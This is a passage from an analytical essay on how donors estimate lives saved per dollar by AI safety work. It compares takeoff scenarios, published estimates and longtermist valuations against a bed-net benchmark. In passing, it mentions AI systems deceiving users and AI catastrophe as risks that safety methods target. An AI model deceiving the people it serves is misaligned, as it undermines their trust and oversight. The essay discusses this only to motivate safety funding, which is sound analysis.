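That last adjustment counts both for and against the idea of an explosion. If ideas are getting harder to find, AI has to multiply labor by more and more each year just to keep progress at its new speed. Cotra thinks it may well do so, and her simplest extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year. But nobody can infer r from a single doubling of speed, because research gets faster when AI takes over work that people used to do, even if r is 0.5. Once AI does nearly all the research, r will determine whether the pace keeps rising without faster growth in computing.

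Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, makes a similar distinction. He now expects full automation of AI research considerably sooner than he did, but is only moderately more confident that progress will then accelerate. He thinks the findings rule out the strictest view of bottlenecks, that extra labor achieves little without extra computing power, because labor alone seems to have roughly doubled the pace. A shortage of computing power could still slow progress later. Even if acceleration never sustains itself, he thinks automation would make AI progress two to three times faster, which he doesn't think the world can handle.

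### Fast and concentrated

If one company or government pulls ahead within a year or two, a small project has few people to persuade. It might influence the rules the leader trains into its models, who inside the organization may give those models orders, or whether outsiders can inspect what happens there. For example, the nonprofit METR got access to internal data from Anthropic, a leading AI company, and its assessment changed forecasts well beyond the company. But METR needed Anthropic's permission, and a company racing for a decisive lead might refuse it.

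Changing one decision may also have less effect than it seems to. In August 2026 OpenAI restricted research on Astra, then its most advanced model, because of concerns that it could carry out cyberattacks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) reports that computing devoted to Astra-class models, in the training work OpenAI tracked, fell by 59% over the following week. Increased work on other models offset about 85% of the drop. A campaigner who had won that restriction would mostly have shifted research to other models rather than stopped it.

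Later correction is least likely in this scenario, so it gives the best reason to act early. But a donor has to pick a project before knowing who will lead. If there are five plausible leaders and the project can influence only one, its expected value is about a fifth of what it would be if the donor knew the winner.

### Fast and widespread

In Hanson's version, dozens of firms advance quickly together. If one of ten equally important companies adopts a rule, that rule covers only a tenth of the AI systems. If a single careless company could cause a catastrophe, the rule may achieve almost nothing until the other nine adopt it too.

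But the leaks that keep any firm from getting far ahead also spread safety methods between firms. If a researcher publishes a cheap way to catch an AI deceiving its users, every company can use it without further donations. This only works if the method costs companies little or improves their products, because firms in a close race will be tempted to drop anything that slows them down. To get costlier measures adopted, a project would have to work through governments.

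If no single actor ever takes control, rivals and governments will still have the power to respond when one company makes a mistake. But they may not have time to respond if AI compresses several years of progress into one, so early work on draft laws and tests could keep much of its value.

### Slow

If r is low or bottlenecks slow progress, AI might transform the world over several decades. Governments and courts would have time to notice problems and could try several remedies, so an early project would matter less. Suppose they would reverse nine out of ten of the mistakes that a project is meant to prevent. A $1,000 gift that needed to cut the risk of universal catastrophe by one in four billion would now need to cut the risk of the original mistake by one in 400 million. If they would reverse 999 out of 1,000, the gift would need to cut that risk by one in four million. Donors can still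 make the case at those odds, but they need a much more effective project.

Slow progress helps projects that train people or start new fields, because the field has more time to grow. If a field of 1,000 people doubles every two years, one extra person at the start leads to four extra people after four years and 32 after ten. But by then the field has about 32,000 people, and the later recruits are probably doing less urgent work than the first thousand.

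Even if AI advances slowly, early gifts keep most of their value where mistakes are hard to undo. If a company publishes the weights of a dangerous model (the numbers that make it work), anyone can copy them, and no later government can recall the copies. A project that persuaded the company to test the model first could prevent a release that thirty more years of careful regulation could not reverse.

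## How are the estimates of impact per dollar calculated?

Most estimates of how many lives an AI cause saves come from one formula:

lives saved per dollar = people affected × reduction in the probability of catastrophe ÷ cost in dollars

Suppose a programme costs $100 million and lowers the chance of human extinction by 0.01 percentage points, say from 10% to 9.99%. About 8.3 billion people are alive, so the programme saves 830,000 lives in expectation, at about $120 each. At GiveWell's benchmark of roughly $5,000 per life, the same money would save 20,000 lives.

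To match the benchmark, the programme needs to reduce the risk by about 0.00024 percentage points, or one chance in 415,000. A reduction ten times as large would meet the tenfold standard.

The reduction in risk has to be in percentage points. A project that removes a hundredth of a 10% risk lowers it by 0.1 points, while one that removes a hundredth of a 1% risk lowers it by only 0.01 points. Estimators usually start with a guess at the total risk and multiply it by the share they think a project could remove.

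### Salamon's eight lives per dollar

Anna Salamon gave the last talk at the 2009 Singularity Summit, the Singularity Institute's annual conference. She argued that people should write down rough estimates before making big decisions, and then made one for AI. A LessWrong post, *Back of the envelope calculations around the singularity*, lists her four inputs:

- an 80% chance that someone eventually builds advanced AI, if nothing else kills off humanity first
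- an 80% chance that this AI, without safeguards, kills everyone
- a 40% chance that people manage to create safeguards
- a 30% chance that current work is what saves them.

Multiplying these gives 7.7%, which appears as 7% in accounts of the talk. With about 7 billion people alive at the time, that is roughly 500 million lives in expectation. Salamon then divided the lives by the effort needed. A reader quoted her below a fundraising appeal by the Singularity Institute (2011): "Per $100 of funding, also something like 800 lives". She gave the same number for half a day of someone's time.

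At eight lives per dollar, 500 million lives imply a total cost of about $60 million, enough to pay for around 1,200 years of one person's work at $100 per half day. This implied cost matters more than the four percentages. If Salamon had halved every percentage, the chance of success would have fallen to about 0.5%, and a life would still have cost only $2. If the work had cost $60 billion instead of $60 million, a life would have cost about $120. Donors have since spent several times $60 million on AI safety, and few people in the field would say that this money bought anything like a 7% chance of saving the world.

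Salamon told her audience, "Don't trust this calculation too much". She said it contained many simplifications and guesses, and that people should redo it more carefully if the stakes looked high. But she also said the bargain seemed robust. She thought that if AI took off slowly, the result might be a tenth as large and still unprecedented.

People argued about the calculation for years. The 7% was the chance that the work would succeed, which is the number the formula requires. The New Atlantis (2009), a magazine that covered the conference, misreported it as the risk from AI and called the exercise "especially silly". A commenter on the LessWrong post objected to the inputs, saying that a statement like "Probability that AI will kill us = 80%" has no content.

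One reader commented on the 2011 appeal that a rough calculation with such a result is probably wrong. Another, Peter Wildeford, who later co-founded the research group Rethink Priorities, wrote that if the figure was true he would give his money to the Institute. A third calculated that saving eight lives out of 7 billion per dollar means each dollar has about a one-in-a-billion chance of preventing extinction, so doubling the Institute's budget for a year would have about a 1 in 2,000 chance. This reader thought that was high for a charity with nothing to show but its stated aim, though not obviously crazy. The estimate is easier to judge in this form because most people have a better feel for 1 in 2,000 than for one in a billion.

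In 2013 a critic published Salamon's estimate of eight lives per dollar without her warning, and presented it as a claim about donations to MIRI. Defenders replied that the estimate was about making AI go well in general, and that MIRI was pursuing only one way to do that. But one defender rejected Salamon's claim that the result was robust, and Salamon agreed with the objection. She wrote that the issue looked more complicated to her than it had in 2009, and that her estimate was now lower, though still high.

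The LessWrong post also considers two kinds of AI: "clean" AI, whose behavior people can prove things about, and "messy" AI, which works partly by experiment. It gives clean AI a 20% chance and messy AI a 60% chance. After adjusting Salamon's inputs for each, it finds a 1.4% chance that current work saves humanity from clean AI and a 1.8% chance for messy AI. But the Institute was working on clean AI and, the post argues, discouraging work on messy AI. A gift to the Institute might therefore do harm if AI turned out to be messy, a problem that smaller percentages would not fix. Today's language models are much closer to the messy kind.

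### A hundred papers about safety

*Safety Culture and the Marginal Effect of a Dollar* came out of an evening's discussion at a rationality workshop. It describes a project to fund research papers that persuade AI researchers to take safety seriously. The model assumes that one researcher, chosen at random, will have the key insight for advanced AI, and that humanity survives only if that researcher is careful. It puts the risk from AI at 10% and assumes that 100 good papers would persuade 30% of researchers. Each paper is assumed to cost $100,000, about the full cost of a graduate student for a year.

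So $10 million lowers the risk by 3 percentage points (30% of 10%). Each dollar therefore lowers it by three in a billion, which for 7 billion people is 21 lives. The post gives the figure as "a little over two", apparently because of an arithmetic error. Its author doubted even that lower figure and looked for a reason to divide it by 1,000, but found none. Dividing 21 lives per dollar by 1,000 would still give a cost of about $50 a life.

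Readers gave several reasons why the model's estimate is too high. Yudkowsky pointed out that worrying about safety doesn't teach a researcher how to build a safe AI, which may need a completely different design. The researcher might give up, and then the next one would build the dangerous version. Another commenter thought careless teams would tend to finish first because precautions take time, so choosing the winner at random makes safety look too likely. The writer agreed that the model overestimates but doubted that it was off by orders of magnitude.

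Yudkowsky's objection seems to me the most damaging one.

In the model, 100% of worried researchers would go on to build a safe AI. No survey could test that rate, though one could test whether papers change researchers' minds. If the rate were one in 1,000 and the other inputs were right, saving a life would cost about $50.

### What the next researcher adds

Other estimates start from the whole field and work out one person's share. Jordan Taylor's *Expected impact of a career in AI safety under different opinions* (2022) gives alignment researchers a 10% chance of averting disaster in the scenarios where their work plausibly matters, and divides that by the number of people expected in the field. A commenter objected that this gives the average impact per person, while someone choosing a career needs to know the marginal impact of joining. A field of 500 people probably has much more than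 half the chance of success of a field of 1,000.

The commenter suggested assuming that each doubling of total research removes a fixed share of the remaining risk. Suppose that share is 5%, and that the total has grown from 15 researcher-years to about 15,000, which is about ten doublings. Research would then have removed about 40% of the original risk, but the next researcher-year would remove only about a ninth as much as the average one so far.

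In 2026 a first-year student at the University of Pennsylvania used this method to estimate what one more early-career safety researcher achieves. The published result is unreliable because its figure for the risk of catastrophe, which the student later disowned, misquoted a group of forecasters by a factor of more than 30. The method works just as well with other numbers. The example here uses a 10% risk and a cost of $150,000 a year, and keeps three of the student's inputs: 15,000 researcher-years in total, 5% of the risk removed per doubling, and a 30% chance that nobody equally good would have taken the job.

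- One more researcher-year is about a ten-thousandth of a doubling.
- It lowers the risk by about one in 2 million, which is worth 4,000 lives in expectation.
- Allowing for the 30% leaves about 1,200 lives, at $125 each.

If each doubling removes 0.05% of the risk instead of 5%, saving a life costs $12,500, and the donor would do more good by buying nets. The student took the 5% from a forum comment that suggested 5% to 10%, and wrote that nobody had measured it.

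The student also lowered the estimated value of the nets. If AI soon ends poverty, a child saved by a net this year might have survived anyway, or at least the charity's later work will become unnecessary. If AI kills everyone in a few years, the child gains only those few years. Most comparisons leave out these possibilities, although they affect every charity whose benefits arrive over decades.

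### What a hundredth of a percentage point costs

A study written to help grantmakers gives three estimates of how much a funder should be willing to pay to lower existential risk by 0.01 percentage points. It doesn't start from any particular project.

The lowest figure is about $5.4 million per 0.01 percentage points of existential risk removed. At that price, the donors who care about existential risk could eliminate all of it with the money they already have, so they should eagerly fund any such project. The highest is about $3 billion, which comes from a scenario where 10 to 100 million people work for 5 to 50 years and reduce the risk from 100% to zero. If a project costs more than that, the same approach could not eliminate the risk even with a large part of humanity working on it.

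The estimated cost for technical AI safety research falls between these and is based on guesses about what the whole field achieves. It ranges from $1.8 million to $1.25 billion, with a median of about $27 million.

Funders can compare offers against these prices, but the study warns against confusing them with the value of a reduction in risk. Its author would pay $6,000 for good headphones if necessary, but can buy excellent ones for under $500. Similarly, at $5,000 a life, lowering the risk of extinction by 0.01 percentage points is worth about $4 billion. A funder who paid that much would do only as much good per dollar as bed nets do, and would be overpaying if another project offered the same reduction for $27 million.

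Other writers give much higher prices. *Reducing the nearterm risk of human extinction is not astronomically cost-effective?* collects the minimum standards of cost-effectiveness that people have proposed for funding work on existential risk. The median standard is a reduction in risk of 2.17 × 10⁻¹³ per dollar, or about $460 million per 0.01 percentage points. These are standards for accepting a project, so actual projects may do better or worse.

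*The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction* counts only the benefit to people who already exist. It assumes that the risk of extinction this century is 1%, and that spending $1 billion every year would lower it to 0.99%. Reducing the risk by 0.01 percentage points would therefore cost $100 billion over the century, or an average of $9,200 per year of life saved. For comparison, if a bed net saves a child who lives another 60 years, each year costs about $83.

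In a prize-winning forum essay, Arel's pessimistic case assumes that 100,000 people work on existential risk for 10,000 years and raise the chance of lasting safety by one percentage point. At $100 an hour, this costs $100 trillion. Arel then counts 10¹⁶ people who might live on Earth over the next billion years, allows a 99% chance that nobody today can affect them, and still gets one life per $100. More optimistic assumptions about the future give 10³⁶ or even 10⁷² lives per dollar. Counting only people alive now, the pessimistic figure is $1.2 million per life, and most of the work would come too late to help them.

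The table converts these estimates to the same terms, counting 8.3 billion living people and nobody else.

| Estimate | Price of 0.01 percentage points | Cost per life |
|---|---|---|
| *Safety Culture and the Marginal Effect of a Dollar* | $33,000 | $0.04 |
| Salamon's talk | $88,000 | $0.11 |
| Grantmaking study, lowest price | $5.4 million | $6.50 |
| Grantmaking study, technical safety research (median) | $27 million | $32 |
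| The $100 million example | $100 million | $120 |
| Median funding standard | $460 million | $560 |
| Grantmaking study, highest price | $3 billion | $3,600 |
| *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction* | $100 billion | $120,000 |
| Arel, pessimistic case | $1 trillion | $1.2 million |

The rows are not strictly comparable, because some are about AI and others about every existential risk, and some are averages for a whole field while others are standards for new grants. Even so, the highest price is about 30 million times the lowest.

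### Which input decides the result

Every row uses the same number of people, so that number can't explain the spread. An estimate that leaves out future generations can include at most 8.3 billion lives. If a catastrophe killed only half of those people, the cost per life in the $100 million example would double from $120 to $240.

People disagree more about the size of the risk. In a forecasting tournament that Karger and colleagues ran, forecasters with strong track records put the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, and specialists put it at 3%. In 2022, the forecasting group Samotsvety put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 25%, about 66 times the lowest figure. If the $100 million programme removes a thousandth of the risk, saving a life costs about $3,200 when the risk is 0.38% and $48 when it is 25%, both below $5,000.

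The share of the risk that the money removes has no such limits. If the programme removes a millionth of a 10% risk instead of a thousandth, saving a life costs $120,000. Arel thinks that a particular person's work on existential risk could do up to 100,000 times more or less than the average, and that much of this work may do harm. Donors have no record of averted extinctions to help them tell the effective projects from the ineffective or harmful ones.

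The blog Slate Star Codex quotes a critic who calls the probabilities in these estimates "literally just made up". The critic writes that a $1,000 gift to MIRI might lower the chance that AI kills everyone by 10⁻¹⁷, or only by 10⁻⁶⁵. If only people alive today are counted, even the larger reduction works out to $12 billion per life saved. A donor can therefore get any answer by changing the assumed probability.

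But a very small probability is also a guess, and it can be as hard to defend as a large one. Suppose $1,000 lowers the risk by 10⁻¹⁷, and each further $1,000 lowers it by the same amount. Then $100 trillion, about a year of the world's economic output, would lower it by one in a million. Someone could believe this about one badly chosen charity, but it is much harder to believe about everything anyone might do to make AI safer, unless the risk is already close to zero.

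### Why multiplying averages can mislead

Suppose a donor's best guesses are that the risk is 10% and that $100 million removes 0.1% of it. Multiplying them gives a reduction of 0.01 percentage points, as in the first example. But the donor may think two views are equally likely. On one, AI is very hard to control, so the risk is 19% and the money removes only 0.01% of it. On the other, control is fairly easy, so the risk is 1% and the money removes 0.19% of it. The average risk is still 10% and the average share removed is still 0.1%, but the reduction is only 0.0019 points on either view, so saving a life costs about $630 instead of $120.

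The error can also go the other way. If the money removed 0.19% of the risk in the dangerous case and 0.01% in the safe one, saving a life would cost about $66. The estimate therefore needs to use how well the money would work in the cases where the danger is real, rather than how well it would work on average.

The estimate also depends on which average is used. In the grantmaking study's simulations of technical safety research, the median price of a 0.01-point reduction was $27 million, but the mean was about $94 billion, because in a few runs the research achieves almost nothing and the price becomes enormous. A donor with a fixed sum to give should instead average the reduction per dollar, which works out to about $7.4 million per 0.01 points. In the table's terms, the median is $32 a life, the mean is $113,000, and the figure for a fixed sum is $9. The $9 figure depends heavily on the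 most optimistic runs.

In 2023, Rethink Priorities built a model to compare health, animal welfare and existential risk projects. Users enter a range for each input instead of a single number. The model draws 150,000 random combinations and calculates the outcome of each, including whether the project fails or backfires. By default, a small AI project has a 96.4% chance of having no effect and, if it has one, a 70% chance that the effect is good. At those rates, about 25 out of 1,000 such projects would help and 11 would do harm.

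Even 150,000 draws were far too few. A project that changes the chance of extinction by one in 100,000 makes a difference in only one or two of them, so the result depends on what the future happens to look like in those draws. When Rethink Priorities included a long future, the estimated value of existential risk projects switched between positive and negative from one run to the next, and became stable only after billions of draws. Most of the estimated value came from extreme values of a few inputs. People know least about these extremes, and whoever sets the range for an input decides how extreme it can get.

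The model also draws each input independently, so it has the same weakness as the donor's two averages. For example, Rethink Priorities says that if projects were more likely to backfire in the futures where humanity would spread through space fastest, their expected value could become massively negative. It knows of no particular reason to expect this link, but says the possibility should make people hesitate to accept the results.

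In May 2026 Rethink Priorities launched a fund that uses a newer model to divide donors' money among causes. The model combines recommendations based on 14 worldviews, which differ in how they treat risk, animals and the future. It also cuts the estimated value of work outside AI by 40%, because AI might make that work pointless. A staff member told a reader that he had arrived at the 40% by informally asking several people, including some at AI labs, and using his own judgment. He said that raising it to 90% would not move much more money to AI, because the recommended split also depends on attitudes to risk, diminishing returns and how the model combines the worldviews.

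Rethink Priorities' *Frequently asked questions* says that very little rigorous research compares different causes, and that no equivalent of GiveWell does so systematically. Rethink Priorities defends its own attempt to compare them by arguing that donors who refuse to use a model still rely on guesses, but keep them in their heads, where nobody can check them.

*Two tools for rethinking existential risk* also argues for breaking a large guess into smaller ones, but warns readers not to take any single result too seriously. The smaller guesses are at least easier to correct. A member of Samotsvety could spot the Pennsylvania student's mistake because the student had stated the risk as a separate input, with a source. Anyone can now replace that number with a different one.

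## How much of the estimated value depends on future generations?

The costs per life in the previous section are based only on the 8.3 billion people alive today. Some donors think those are the right people to count. On a person-affecting view, extinction is bad because it harms the people it kills, and someone who never exists has lost nothing. The total view holds that a happy life adds value even if the person would otherwise never have existed, so the loss from extinction also includes every later generation. The choice between these views can change a project's estimated value by a factor of thousands.

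### Counting only people alive today

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones takes the first view and asks what the United States should spend. He starts from the value that US agencies put on preventing one death, about $10 million. At that price, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 a person, more than a year's GDP per head. For comparison, Americans gave up about 4% of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic to limit a disease with a death rate of around 0.3%.

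Jones's model has a single risk of extinction, ten years away, which is 1% without safety spending. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and a full year's GDP would remove a quarter. Under these assumptions, Jones finds that the country should spend 15.8% of GDP on AI safety every year for ten years. That share falls to 8.3% if the initial risk is only 0.5%, and rises to 29.5% if the model also counts the welfare of one future generation as large as the present one. Jones then ran the model 10 million times with different inputs. The average result was 8.1% of GDP a year, but a third of the runs gave zero, because the risk was too small or the spending did too little to reduce it. Gilson (2026), in an article for Stanford's business school, gives Jones's minimum as 1% of GDP, or more than $310 billion a year.

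These percentages look too high for the assumptions behind them. Spending a year's GDP would cost about $86,000 a person. If that removed half of the removable risk, each American's chance of dying would fall by 0.25 percentage points, which is worth $25,000 at $10 million a life. The spending would therefore cost more than three times what it gains. In the model, the first dollars reduce risk only about 40% more per dollar than that average, so on the main assumptions the best amount to spend would be nothing. The cause seems to be that the model measures spending in decades of GDP but the value of a life in years of consumption, which makes safety spending look ten times as good as it should.

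Jones's broader point still holds if safety work costs less than he assumes. His inputs imply that removing 0.01 percentage points of risk costs about $1 trillion, which matches Arel's pessimistic case, the highest cost estimate in the previous section. At $10 million a life, that reduction is worth about $330 billion to Americans alone. Under every other estimate in that section, the reduction would therefore be worth more than it costs, in most cases by a wide margin.

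A harder problem is knowing what the money would buy. Danial Lashkari, in *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”*, points out that people knew what they were giving up in the pandemic and why, whereas it is less clear what an investment in AI safety involves. Many proposals for reducing the risk would also change how companies develop AI, and a safety budget would not include the cost of those changes.

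In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley propose that the US government spend up to $400 billion over a decade on preventing pandemics, nuclear wars and AI disasters. AI accounts for at most $10 billion of this, and most of the rest is for biological defenses. They think the package would cut the chance of a catastrophe that kills at least five billion people by at least 0.1 percentage points. They argue for that figure by imagining a thousand worlds like ours, and find it plausible that the package would prevent such a catastrophe in at least one of them.

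A cut of that size saves about 180,000 American lives in expectation. Even when Shulman and Thornley use a low value of $7 million a life and discount it by 7% a year for ten years, the benefit is $646 billion, about 80% of which goes to Americans already alive. Their best guess is a cut of 0.5 percentage points, which would make the benefits more than five times the cost.

In *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction*, Gregory Lewis estimates a mean cost of $9,200 per year of life, with a range from $1,500 to $26,000. He counts the 32.5 years that the average person alive in 2018 had left. Lewis thought this compared well with extra health spending in rich countries and badly with the best health work in poor ones. Someone who thinks the risk is ten times as high, and safety work ten times as effective, would get $92 per year of life, close to the $83 for nets.

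His estimate also shows why timing should matter to a donor who counts only people now alive. On this view, preventing a catastrophe in 2100 does little good, since most of those people will have died by then.

### A government's price and a donor's

US agencies will pay $10 million to save an American life, which is 2,000 times the GiveWell benchmark. Counting lives saved in other countries closes part of this gap, because there are about 25 people in the world for every American. But a project that only just meets the US threshold still costs about $400,000 per life saved worldwide, or 80 times the benchmark.

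Shulman and Thornley's package does better than that. If it cuts the risk by 0.1 percentage points, it saves five million people worldwide, at $80,000 each. If it cuts the risk by 0.5 points, the cost falls to $16,000 each. At that lower cost, the package passes the government's test several times over, but a donor would still save three times as many lives by spending the same money on mosquito nets. The government and the donor could both be right to act on their own numbers, since the government is choosing between this package and safer roads, and the donor can choose a malaria charity in Congo.

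However, part of a package can save lives for much less than the package's average cost per life. If the $10 billion for AI cut the risk by 0.1 points on its own, it would save lives at $2,000 each, and a donor could fund that kind of work without paying for the rest.

A donor could also pay to persuade the government. A $1 million campaign with a 1% chance of getting the whole package funded would save 50,000 lives in expectation, at $20 each to the donor. If the government would otherwise have spent the $400 billion saving lives at $10 million each, it would have saved 40,000 people, so the campaign's expected gain is reduced by only 400 lives. The 1% is the weakest part of this estimate because it is invented. If the chance is one in 100,000, each life costs the donor $20,000.

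*Prioritizing x-risks may require caring about future people*, a forum post, also objects to using the government's standard and uses the donor's instead. It assumes that spending $100 million a year for 30 years would cut a 10% risk from AI by a hundredth, to 9.9%. Counting only living people, that costs $375 per life saved, a twelfth of the $4,500 the post gives for GiveWell's charities. One reader replied that the first billion dollars spent on existential risk probably does far more than later money, and guessed that returns would fall by a factor of 10 to 100. That would raise the cost to between $3,750 and $37,500 per life. On these numbers, a donor who cares only about living people has no clear reason to prefer the AI cause.

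### Adding everyone who might live later

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, did the most to bring future people into the calculation. His paper "Astronomical Waste" (2003) argued that anyone who wants as much total welfare as possible should maximize the chance that humanity eventually settles space. "Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority" (2013) showed that the number of future lives would be huge even if humanity never left Earth. If a billion people live on Earth at any time for another billion years, there will be 10¹⁶ lives of a hundred years each. Lowering the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point would then be worth a hundred million lives.

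Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, apply this reasoning to AI spending. They assume a 0.1% chance of an AI catastrophe this century, which they call highly conservative, and think that $1 billion of well-chosen spending would prevent at least a hundredth of it. So $1 billion lowers the risk by 0.001 percentage points. The benefit depends on how many people are still to come, and they give three estimates:

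- With 10¹⁴ future people, every $100 saves 100 lives. This allows ten billion people a century for a million years, with no settlement of space and no conscious computers.
- With 10¹⁸, it saves a million lives.
- With 10²⁴, their main estimate, it saves a trillion.

They estimate that $100 spent on nets saves 0.025 lives, while $100 spent on AI saves 0.008, about a third as many, if only people alive today count. With the same risk, project and price, AI saves more lives than nets only when future people are included.

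The largest estimates come from unlikely scenarios. Greaves and MacAskill note that even a 0.01% chance of people filling the Milky Way adds at least 10³² to the expected number of future lives, which raises the question of whether a donor should act on such small chances. Under their lowest estimate, which avoids this problem, spending on AI still does 4,000 times as much expected good as spending on bed nets.

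### If every century is dangerous

All these totals assume that if humanity avoids an AI catastrophe, it will survive for a million or a billion years. But something else might kill everyone in the next century or the one after. In *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, Thorstad (2022) calculates how this risk affects the value of safety work, using a model he credits to Toby Ord and Thomas Adamczewski.

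Suppose that each century humanity survives has the same value, v, and that the chance of extinction in each century is r. The chance of surviving the first century is 1 − r, the chance of surviving two is (1 − r)², and so on. The expected value of the whole future is therefore

v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r

If r is 20%, the future is worth only four centuries. If r is 0.1%, it is worth 999.

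Now suppose a project cuts this century's risk by a fraction f and leaves later centuries as they were. The gain follows in three steps:

1. The risk falls from r to (1 − f)r, so the chance of surviving this century rises by fr.
2. Surviving this century is worth v for the century itself, plus v(1 − r)/r for the expected future after it. These add up to v/r.
3. The project's value is fr × v/r, which is fv.

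Halving this century's risk is worth half a century of human life whether the risk starts at 20% or 2%, because r cancels out. When the risk is higher, a project can remove more of it, but the people it saves will probably die out sooner. Removing all of this century's risk gains only one century, although the Earth may stay habitable for a billion years.

Greaves and MacAskill's project removes a fixed 0.001 percentage points of risk instead of a fraction of it, so its value depends on r. Each point is worth more when later centuries are safer. With ten billion lives a century and a 20% extinction risk in each, $1 billion saves 500,000 lives at $2,000 each, which is 2.5 times the benchmark. With a 1% risk, it saves ten million lives at $100 each, or 50 times the benchmark. The more dangerous donors think every century is, the less reason they have to fund the project. Because r includes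 all causes of extinction, this also applies to a donor who thinks AI is safe but expects engineered plagues.

Thorstad also models later centuries as worth more than this one, since they may have more people living better lives. If value grows in proportion to time, a 10% cut in a 20% risk is worth half a century instead of a tenth of one. If it grows with the square of time, the cut is worth 4.5 centuries. Growth makes the gain enormous only when the risk is already low. At a risk of 0.2% a century, the same proportional cut is worth almost 50,000 centuries under the faster growth.

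Bostrom's figure of a hundred million lives has the same problem. Thorstad (2023) points out in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* that Bostrom's small change in risk covers the entire billion years. To have a one in 100 million chance of lasting that long, humanity would need to bring the risk down to about two in a million per century. Many longtermists put the risk this century at 15 to 20%, around 100,000 times as high. A tiny reduction in the total risk over a billion years therefore requires a vast reduction in the risk per century, and people alive today have little control over most of those centuries.

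There may also be far fewer future people than Bostrom assumes. Thorstad cites a projection by the economists Mike Geruso and Dean Spears in which birth rates settle at 1.66 children per woman and the population keeps shrinking. In that case, only 20 to 30 billion more people would be born, even if nothing kills humanity off. With 30 billion future lives, the estimated value of Greaves and MacAskill's project would be about twice the benchmark. But Geruso and Spears extrapolate from current trends, and an intelligence explosion could change how people live or create digital minds, whose numbers wouldn't be limited by birth rates.

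### If the danger passes

Many longtermists believe that humanity is going through an unusually dangerous period and will be much safer afterwards. Thorstad calls this the time of perils hypothesis and agrees that, if true, it could restore the huge estimates of value.

Suppose the risk of human extinction is 20% a century for two centuries and 0.01% a century after that. If humanity survives the first two centuries, it can expect to last about 10,000 more. A project that removes a tenth of this century's risk raises the chance of surviving this century by two percentage points. Since the chance of surviving the next century is 80%, the project raises the chance of surviving both by 1.6 points. That adds about 160 centuries to humanity's expected future. If the risk stayed at 20% a century forever, the same project would add only a tenth of a century.

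The gain is large only if both parts of the hypothesis are true, that the dangerous period is short and that the later risk is very low. If the dangerous period lasts ten centuries instead of two, the gain drops to 27 centuries, because humanity will probably not survive it. If the period lasts two centuries but the later risk is 1%, the gain is only 1.6 centuries.

Thorstad doubts that the risk will fall so far, and considers three reasons people give for expecting it to:

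- Humanity may become wiser and more united. Thorstad replies that unity would not be enough. A country with 5% of the world's people that began to care equally about everyone would have twenty times as many people to protect, but the example above needs the risk to fall 2,000-fold.
- Richer societies may spend more on safety because they have more to lose. Thorstad thinks this is the best of the three arguments. But he replies that the main dangers come from new technology, and safety technology can add to them. A system for deflecting asteroids, for instance, could also steer one towards Earth. Each country also has a reason to leave the expense to others.
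- People may settle other planets. This would help against asteroids and volcanoes, but Ord puts the natural risks over the next century at one in 10,000 and the total at one in six. Most of the danger comes from people, who would take it with them.

He leaves aside a fourth reason, that AI itself might end the danger, because it raises too many other questions. This reason matters most for donors to AI causes. The Singularity Institute's executive director relied on it in *Reply to Holden on The Singularity Institute*, arguing that a superintelligence with good aims could prevent every other existential catastrophe, perhaps for billions of years.

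If that is right, a safe AI would end the dangerous period, and the multiplier could be enormous. But the argument also requires some AI, or the people directing it, to be powerful enough to stop anyone anywhere from causing a catastrophe, and to stay both powerful and well-intentioned for thousands of centuries. If AI power remains spread among many companies and countries, humanity could handle AI well and still face the same risk from engineered diseases. Preventing one AI accident would then have only the value that Thorstad's first model gives.

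A donor can think a safe future is unlikely and still expect a donation to do far more good than the benchmark. At Greaves and MacAskill's price, the donation is worth 4,000 times the benchmark if the danger lasts only two centuries, and 2.5 times if the risk stays at 20% forever. A donor who gives the first case a 1% chance and the second 99% should expect about 40 times the benchmark. Thorstad's mathematics shows that a long possible future isn't enough by itself to produce a large multiple, but on these figures the expected multiple falls below ten only if the donor gives the safe future less than about a 0.2% chance.

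### Effects that fade

In *The epistemic challenge to longtermism*, Christian Tarsney (2023) asks how long the effects of a present act will last. He compares two ways of spending $1 million. One is a public health programme that gives 10,000 extra years of healthy life. The other, in the example from the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of the paper, is research to prevent a pandemic that would cause an existential catastrophe.

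If the research succeeds, the world is better in every later year until some outside event wipes out the difference. For example, humanity might die out from another cause, and then having survived the pandemic no longer matters. Tarsney assumes that such events have the same chance of happening each year. One is more likely to have happened as time passes, so he counts each later year for less. But he also supposes that people begin to settle the stars after a thousand years, spreading in all directions at a tenth of the speed of light, so the number of settled stars then grows roughly with the cube of time.

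According to Thorstad, the research does more expected good than the alternative if the chance of a nullifying event is below 0.0135% a year, or about 1.3% a century. Thorstad thinks settlers would fill each planet before moving on. If they spend a thousand years on each and then travel five light-years to the next, the break-even rate drops to about 0.145% a century.

Tarsney's break-even rate implies that he assumes $1 million would raise the chance of survival by only about two in 100 trillion. Greaves and MacAskill's figures imply one in 100 million for the same sum, which is 500,000 times as much. With an effect as small as Tarsney's, the research can compete with the health programme only if people settle other star systems. If nobody ever left Earth, and the rate were still 1.3% a century, the research would do less than a ten-thousandth as much good as the health programme on Tarsney's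 assumption, but 37 times as much on Greaves and MacAskill's.

Tarsney concludes that the case for longtermism looks strong to someone who simply maximizes expected value, but that on some plausible views of the world it depends heavily on tiny chances of enormous benefits.

The table uses Greaves and MacAskill's estimate that $1 billion would reduce the risk from AI by 0.001 percentage points, and varies only the assumptions about the future. Its benchmark is malaria nets, at $5,000 per life saved. It leaves out the nets' effects on later generations, although a child saved from malaria may have descendants.

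| View of the future | Lives saved per $1 billion | Multiple of the GiveWell benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Only people alive today count | 83,000 | 0.4 |
| 30 billion more people are born | 380,000 | 1.9 |
| The risk is 20% in every century | 500,000 | 2.5 |
| Effects fade by 1.3% a century, and nobody leaves Earth | 7.4 million | 37 |
| The risk is 20% for two centuries, then 0.01% | 800 million | 4,000 |
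| 10¹⁴ people are still to come | 1 billion | 5,000 |
| 10²⁴ people are still to come | 10¹⁹ | 50 trillion |

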